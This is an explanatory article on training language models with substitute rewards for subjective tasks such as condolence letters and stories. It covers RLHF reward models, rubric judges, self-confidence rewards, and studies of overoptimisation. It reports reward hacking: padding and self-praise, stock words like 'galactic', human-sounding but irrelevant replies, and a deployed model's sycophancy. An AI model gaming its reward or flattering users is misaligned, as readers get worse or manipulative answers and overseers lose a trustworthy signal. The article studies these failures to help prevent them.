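# How RLHF, rubric scores from an LLM judge and self-confidence rewards fail when models are trained on subjective tasks

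## What replaces the answer key when a task has no checkable answer?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, a rule assigns that behaviour a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It has succeeded most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a short program can calculate the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests.

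Many requests to language models have no answer that a program can check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites a measurement that 56.4% of real use consists of open-ended requests, such as stories, advice and brainstorming. Developers use three other sources of reward to train models on these requests: a network fitted to human choices between answers, a second language model that scores answers against written criteria, and a measure of the trained model's confidence in the words it wrote.

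### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and randomly draws one according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which researchers call the policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) maps the other reinforcement learning terms onto text: the action is the next token, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the reward, when it rates whole answers, arrives once, after the last token.

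In a training step the model draws several answers to one prompt, and the reward function gives each a number. The algorithm then shifts the model's parameters so that the tokens of better answers become more probable and the tokens of worse answers less so. "Better" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each answer with the others drawn for the same prompt:

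$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The algorithm makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the adjustment is. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

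Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.22 gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 give exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lets small differences in reward affect training as strongly as large ones, which does no harm if the differences are real but a good deal if they are noise in the scoring. Motwani and colleagues use a variant that leaves out the division. *RePO* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

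In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore makes every sentence in a poor letter less probable, including the good ones, and reinforces any bad sentences in a good letter. A sentence's own effect on the reward can emerge only over many samples in which it appears alongside different sentences.

### Verifiable, open-ended and subjective tasks

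*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls a task verifiable when a definite ground truth settles whether an answer is correct, as with a sum or a program, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics and creativity. But a task can lack a checkable answer without its criteria being subjective. No program can mark the reply to a patient who asks about a rash, yet physicians can write down much of what a good reply must contain, as they did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria for each. With a short story, two competent readers can understand every line and still disagree about whether it is better than another story. It is useful to keep the word "subjective" for non-verifiable tasks like this one, where competent people disagree about which answer is better.

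"Open-ended" is a looser term that covers both the rash and the story. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes open-ended tasks as having several valid answers, each of which may satisfy only some aspects of the request. Parts of an open-ended task may still be checkable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks semi-verifiable when a program or a reference answer can settle some of the requirements.

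These distinctions matter because researchers have tested the substitute rewards on all of these kinds of task, and a result from one kind may not hold for another. A list of criteria for medical advice is based on agreement among physicians. There is less agreement to draw on in creative writing, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, lists low agreement between human raters as one of the field's standing problems.

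Writing a condolence letter is a largely subjective task. In an invented example, Anna asks a model for a short letter to her colleague Ruth, whose father, Martin, died last week. Anna met him once, when he drove two hours to bring Ruth a forgotten passport and washed up the teacups before he left. She can cover Ruth's Thursday shift. The model generates four different letters.

Letter A is plain and specific:

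> Dear Ruth, I was so sorry to hear about your father. I only met him once, when he drove two hours with your passport and then wouldn't leave until he had washed up the teacups. I have thought of that often. I'll take your Thursday shift for as long as you like. Love, Anna

Letter B is long, and ends by praising itself:

> Dear Ruth,
>
> I'm so sorry that your father has died. I'll always remember how generous Martin was the day he drove two hours to bring you your passport, and even washed up the teacups. I'm here for you, and I'll gladly cover your Thursday shift.
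>
> With sympathy,
> Anna
>
> This letter is warm, sincere and personal, and it balances comfort with respect.

Letter C would satisfy a checklist (name the dead man, express sympathy, recall a memory, acknowledge grief, offer specific help, ask for no reply), but it is stiff:

> Dear Ruth, I wish to express my sympathy on the death of your father, Martin. I recall that he once drove for two hours to deliver your passport and washed the teacups. This was helpful of him. You may be experiencing grief, which is normal. I am available to cover your Thursday shift. No reply is necessary. Yours sincerely, Anna

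Letter D consists of stock phrases:

> Dear Ruth, I am so sorry for your loss. Words cannot express how sad I was to hear the news. Your father will live on in your heart. My thoughts are with you at this difficult time. If there is anything I can do, please don't hesitate to ask. With deepest sympathy, Anna

A program can count the words in each letter and look for Martin's name. It cannot settle which letter Anna should send.

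### Three recipes for a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, producing the InstructGPT models. Labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They fitted it so that the difference between two answers' scores reflects the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. The reward model can then score new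 answers without a human, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Rubric rewards replace human comparisons with a written list of criteria. Benchmarks such as HealthBench already used rubrics to evaluate finished models when *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made them the reward in training. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones, a strong language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, a second language model, the judge, assessed 16 sampled answers per prompt against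 these criteria. In one version, the judge decides whether an answer satisfies each criterion, and the reward is the satisfied criteria's share of the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In the other version, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark did better overall, and on HealthBench it beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. An ordinary answer key is a rubric with one criterion, which is that the answer matches the known solution. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes using them alongside an answer key, to grade the reasoning the key ignores, and on tasks without a key.

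A self-confidence reward needs neither labellers nor a judge. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to every possible token at each position in its answer, which show whether it strongly favoured one token or spread the probability over many. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) turn these probabilities into a score called self-certainty, which rises as the model's predictions move away from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They replace the correctness reward in GRPO's advantage calculation with this score. They expected this to help because models tend to be less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems without the solutions, and its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Ordinary GRPO, which used the solutions, reached 63.6%.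 Other researchers proposed related rewards at about the same time, including negative entropy, which is higher when a probability distribution is less spread out.

The methods differ in where human judgement enters. In RLHF, it enters through the reward model. With a rubric, it enters through the criteria and the reference answers behind them, though the standards the judge learned in its own training also affect the scores. Self-confidence adds no new human judgement, and Yang and colleagues warn that a probable answer may not be correct. To score Anna's four letters, RLHF would need people to have compared similar texts, and a rubric would need someone to write down what a condolence letter should contain. Self-confidence would need only the probabilities the model gave each word as it wrote.

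### How far a reward can move the model

Maximising a reward without restraint can carry the policy into text unlike anything the reward model met in its own training. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the policy and a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. To compute this divergence, one takes the answers the policy now writes and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two grounds for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety among the answers. They also state the policy that solves the problem exactly:

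$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalised. $Z(x)$ is the rest of the expression summed over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then renormalised.

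If a model can write only two answers, one with probability 0.9 and reward 0 and the other with probability 0.1 and reward 1, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of the better-rewarded answer from 0.1 to 0.23. With $\beta = 0.1$, that probability rises to 0.9996. An answer that starts with probability zero stays there whatever its reward. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because renormalising cancels it. Errors in the reward are also exponentiated. If a reward model overrates one answer by 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of that answer against any correctly rated one end up about 20 times too high.

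The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which real runs don't reach. It holds only roughly for GRPO, which also rescales each prompt's rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. Mittal and colleagues note that many recent runs set $\beta$ to zero. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, however unlikely they were under the starting model. Mittal and colleagues also find that the penalty has attracted most interest on non-verifiable tasks, where the reward is easiest to exploit.

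### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Each recipe yields a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of the quality people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true value of an answer minus its proxy reward. A gap that is the same for every answer does no harm, because only differences between rewards affect training. The proxy can do harm when it ranks answers in the wrong order. For example, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges, and even generated rubrics, systematically undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent model prose; a policy trained on those scores would learn to write worse.

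Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for, or while lowering that quality. The model doesn't have to intend this, because the update makes high-scoring text more probable whether the score came from a merit of the text or from a flaw in the scoring. Wang and colleagues argue that reward and quality often rise together early in training, then separate as optimisation pushes the policy toward unusual answers on which the evaluator had little training data. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

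Researchers define reward hacking in different ways. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. In the paper's example, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed makes self-driving cars block a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write fiction against a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained self, as judged by a stronger language model, levelled off early at roughly 55 to 65%. By that measure the stories were still somewhat better than at the start, so the strict definition doesn't apply. The broad definition covers the long stretch in which the score rose but the stories did not improve.

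Designing a proxy that can't be hacked is close to impossible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across all policies that choose at random among actions, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a model can't learn from a constant reward. Any usable reward for Anna's letter can therefore be hacked by some policy. The remaining question is whether training reaches such a policy, and how soon.

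## How does a reward model learned from preferences go wrong?

RLHF has the longest record of the three recipes, and researchers have measured its failures most closely. A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary answers, and training then pushes the policy toward answers that score higher than any of those. The point at which score and quality diverge depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point and on how much preference data the reward model learned from.

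### From choices to scores

A labeller who prefers letter A to letter D supplies a single fact, that A won. To turn such facts into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller choosing answer $y^+$ over answer $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

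The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means finding the network parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

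$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

If the network gives letter A a score of 1.2 and letter D a score of 0.2, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose D. Training raises the chosen letter's score and lowers the other's. The gradient on each score has a size of one minus the probability the network gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for D, so a pair changes the network little when it already gave that choice a high probability.

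The loss uses only the differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary and may vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a letter and 2 for a limerick therefore doesn't mean the letter is better. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because it compares answers only within a prompt. The size of a difference between two answers to the same prompt sets the odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred, with a lead of 1 giving odds of about 2.7 to 1.

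The model also implies that preferences are broadly transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, notes that people violate this in practice. A single score per answer also can't represent differences in taste between labellers.

### Why the errors lie where training goes

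The reward model's loss covers only answers that somebody compared. The model has to extrapolate to all other answers, and nothing in the loss corrects it when it does so badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways this does damage, and two of them matter most here.

One is plain noise. Let the proxy score be the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. An answer whose proxy score lies $s$ above the average has an expected quality above the average of

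$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If true quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise slows improvement but cannot reverse it.

A reversal requires the reward model's errors to grow as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will push the policy to lengths where that is false. They had seen this in the InstructGPT setting, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers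 tend to be long. In that case, adding words without adding information raises the score without improving the answer.

Suppose labellers compared condolence letters of 20 to 120 words and usually preferred the longer ones, which tended to hold more memories of the dead. A reward model fitted to those choices could give its highest score to a 400-word letter. No comparison in the data would correct that score, because the starting policy might write such a letter only once in a hundred thousand attempts. But training raises a letter's probability exponentially with its score, so a badly overrated letter can soon become common.

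### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of many answers at every stage of training, and human labels cost too much for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a model. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the true quality, which they called the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

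They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they drew $n$ answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO and, except in one experiment, no KL penalty. For both methods, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting policy, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-$n$, the divergence equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

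One question in the best-of-$n$ runs was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. From the policy's first ten answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, the same proxy picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and the pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

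The averages follow simple curves. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured from its starting value, fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ here does not refer to the strength of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very close to that point. The researchers link $\alpha$ to the loss from noise and $\beta$ mostly to the errors on unusual answers.

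Later accounts don't always reproduce the second formula. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi describe the 2022 paper's RL curve as a term in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a term in KL, which is the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula. A worked example shows that the difference matters. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, chosen for illustration, setting the derivative of $R_{\text{RL}}$ to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or about 20 nats, where the gold reward is $\beta d \approx 1.79$. The example also assumes that the proxy score grows by 1.2 for each unit of $d$, in keeping with the roughly straight lines that Gao and colleagues observed, and fits the survey's shape so that it peaks at the same point.

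| KL (nats) | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold reward, original RL formula | Gold reward, survey's shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 49 | 7 | 8.4 | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 | 0.79 | −0.93 |

At 100 nats, the policy is still better than the starting policy under the original formula, but much worse under the survey's curve. Someone watching only the proxy score would see steady improvement in both cases.

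Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of these policies by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the original formula, with $\log d$, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. These methods can still overoptimize, because the policy extrapolates from a finite set of comparisons.

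With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and then fell more slowly. More data also helped, though proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a KL penalty added to the reward. The penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving earlier, which had the same effect as early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, both methods only limit how far the policy moves, and choosing that limit well requires a measure of quality other than the reward model, because the proxy score doesn't show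 when the gold score has peaked.

If the developers collect new comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model $k$ times during training, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. In the worked example, four rounds would raise the reward at $d = 4.5$ from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances add across rounds, and they left testing it to others.

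The gold model limits what the experiment can show about people. It belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies and may share their errors, in which case the true fall would be steeper. The experiment also defines the gold model's scores as correct, so it cannot measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### How much movement the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They asked how much gold reward a policy can gain when the reward model has seen $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its start, and they proved that the gain $\Delta$ can't exceed

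$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers in their model that suit a given prompt. They also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit.

The proof treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, whose expected quality is the average. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ compared answers that suit the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, which gives the second term. The first term arises similarly, because moving $K$ nats can raise quality by about as much as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers.

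Adding more of either resource therefore helps very little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by about 40%. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about $\log(pM)$. The absolute figure is hard to use because nobody can determine $p$ from a real dataset, but ten times as many comparisons justify a budget only 2.3 nats larger, whatever the value of $p$.

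They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Growth in proportion to $M$ gave only 0.571. A plain $\log M$ gave 0.990, which was not significantly different from the square root, and the square root was clearly better only for the two larger proxies. The law still held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

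The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so it cannot separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. It used best-of-$n$ selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no policy training and no human labels. Creative writing made up 6.8% of the training prompts. For a developer of a story-writing model, the practical lesson is that collecting more preference data delays the peak slightly but does not remove it.

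### Padding and self-praise in written work

There is no gold model for stories and letters, so the evidence comes from what policies wrote. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways on writing requests, mostly in Chinese. The first run used GRPO with a conventional reward model, which they had fitted to about 200,000 comparisons and which gives each answer a single score. The second used a pairwise generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers, writes out principles suited to the request, criticises both answers and gives each a mark from 0 to 10. The second run also used a different algorithm, which picked one answer from each group at random as a reference and gave each of the others a reward of +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it did not.

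For comparison, the results include a model fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. The in-house scores come from a separate reward model that agreed well with human ratings.

| Model | Mean length | Mean self-explanation | WritingBench (public) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward, GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise reward, new algorithm | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
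| Fine-tuned only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

Jia and colleagues don't say whether the lengths are in characters, tokens or some other unit, so the lengths are useful only for comparing rows. Under the single-score reward, the model explained or praised its own work in 22% of the average response, compared with 4% under the pairwise reward and 10% after fine-tuning alone. Some of the single-score model's responses had already become gibberish early in training. It still scored highest of the three on WritingBench, a public benchmark of writing tasks.

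Letter B shows the same habit in its closing remark that it is warm, sincere and personal. Jia and colleagues give a similar example. The prompt asked for a message to a friend after a break-up, using food as a metaphor and never mentioning the break-up. A model trained on the single-score reward wrote the message under a heading that advertised its emotional intelligence, then added an analysis of the metaphors and their comforting effect. A model trained on the pairwise reward wrote only the message. The difference isn't always so clear. For a farewell card to a cat of fifteen years, both models added notes on the design.

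The single-score model agreed with human preferences on 64.7% of 1,036 cultural and creative writing pairs, against 57.5% for the pairwise model, but training against it produced the worse writer. Accuracy on typical answers therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a reward model judges the answers that optimisation will find. The comparison doesn't isolate the reward model as the cause, though, because the algorithm changed too. A reward of +1 or −1 also limits how much reward any exploit can produce, which may explain some of the improvement.

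The gap between the two methods also depends on the starting model. When Jia and colleagues started from the fine-tuned model instead of the raw one, the two methods' in-house scores were closer, at 3.69 and 3.93. Human raters compared the two resulting models on 166 prompts. They called 120 a tie and preferred the pairwise version on 28 and the single-score version on 18, a difference that chance could easily produce.

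Controlling length solves only part of the padding problem. A per-word penalty lowers the score of a paragraph of self-praise, but it penalises a concrete detail, such as a remembered teacup, at the same rate, and a short boast can still raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between distance from the reference model and win rate but did not cure overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on length than larger ones did.

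### A reward for sounding human

Sometimes the reward model lacks the information it needs to judge correctly. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used two rewards to train a companion model for emotional conversation. One was meant to encourage human-sounding talk and came from a classifier, a language model that reasons about an utterance and labels it as written by a person or a machine. The classifier learned from labels of origin instead of pairwise choices, so it isn't a Bradley–Terry model, but it failed for the same reason. It relied on features that had separated human from machine text in its training data, and the policy learned to produce those features.

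They first prompted frontier models to act as judges, without further training. The reward climbed steadily while the policy wrote increasingly strange text that the judges accepted as human. They then trained their own judge on single utterances without the surrounding conversation, and it learned surface style. Optimising against such a judge produced replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. For example, if someone wrote that a funeral was on Friday, the reply "haha, same here" might pass for human as easily as any other, because the judge isn't given the message it responds to.

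To fix this, Zhang and colleagues took real dialogues and replaced the last reply with a model's, so that the judge had to assess the reply in the context of the conversation. They also swapped the final user messages of two dialogues while leaving the replies in place, so that a natural-sounding reply followed a message it didn't answer. This separates fluency from relevance. They report that it made the judge more robust, and they expect a judge with context to be more coherent but somewhat less flexible.

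An ensemble would not have caught this exploit. Ensembles combine several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or taking the lowest, so that an answer must satisfy all of them. This helps with errors the models make independently, but five judges that never see the conversation will all make the same most important error, and five reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably all overrate length. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members tend to err in similar ways.

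### Writing penalties while the model trains

If nobody can foresee the exploits, one option is to watch for them during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this for creative writing and clinical counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. For creative writing, they used 12,414 story prompts and a published Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. They trained the policy, a 35-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training, for 200 steps.

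When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising and its stories became more alike. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The share of the policy's written reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the internet forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model doesn't score the reasoning. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an external benchmark, the policy's score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

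A KL penalty is poorly suited to stopping this kind of exploit. Suppose 1% of the starting model's stories contained the word. If training moves all the probability onto those stories and changes nothing else about them, the KL divergence from the starting model is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that subtracts 0.46 from the reward, so using the word increases the total reward if it raises the score by more than 0.46. The penalty measures how improbable the new behaviour was under the old policy, which is a poor guide to how bad it is. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the general point that small, well-aimed changes can transform a policy's behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small.

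Baldo and colleagues added a second language model that acts as an inspector. Every five steps it reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts, together with their scores and a note of whether training is reinforcing them. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may add one penalty at a time to a running list, provided it finds the habit under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A third, smaller model then checks every new answer $y$ against the whole list, and the reward becomes

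$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers at step } t)$$

A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it. Differences in Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so deducting 0.5 from one of two evenly matched answers lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 38%.

| Creative writing | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Reward-model score, late in training |
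|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Stopping the ordinary run early, at its best checkpoint, would have saved 4.1 points but still left it 3.2 points below the best checkpoint with penalties. The last column shows how wrong the reward model had become. It scored the unpenalised stories 1.26 higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference predicts that readers would choose them almost four times out of five, yet the benchmark rates them clearly lower.

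The same thing happened in the counselling runs. Under the reward model alone, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such reply does a patient no harm, but a reward model that scores each reply separately can't detect repetition across replies. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the listed habits. Baldo and colleagues also had the policy hold conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the reward model's input included the repetition, but the benchmark score still fell while the reward rose.

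They then tried the obvious remedy of teaching the reward model about its mistakes. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which an answer free of the listed habits beat one that showed them, added these to the original 30,000 or so, and refitted the reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new model exploited it just as before, mostly through different habits. This is consistent with a network extrapolating from finite data, where correcting errors in one region leaves errors in others.

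Penalties apply only after a habit has spread far enough for the inspector to detect it, and checking every answer takes extra computation. The benchmark scores in both settings also come from language models. For counselling, the advantage held under three different judges, but nobody has yet asked human readers whether they prefer the penalised stories.

### When the feedback itself favours flattery

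All these repairs assume that the human choices were sound and that the reward model misread them. Gao and colleagues set aside a second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They gave the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The best-known case in a deployed language model came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic.

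*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes a ChatGPT update that was released on April 25 and that OpenAI began to reverse on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among several changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

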